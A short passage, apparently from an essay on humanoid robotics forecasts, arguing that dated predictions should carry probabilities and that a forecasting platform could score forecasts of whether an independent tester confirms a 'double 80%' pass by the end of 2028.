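None of the dates in the table comes with a probability either. A forecasting platform could get more useful answers by asking people with no stake in robot sales for the probability that an independent tester will report a pass on the double 80% by the end of 2028. Wang Xingxing, Wang He and Wang Xiaogang could answer the same question, and anyone could compare the forecasters' scores once the outcome is known.
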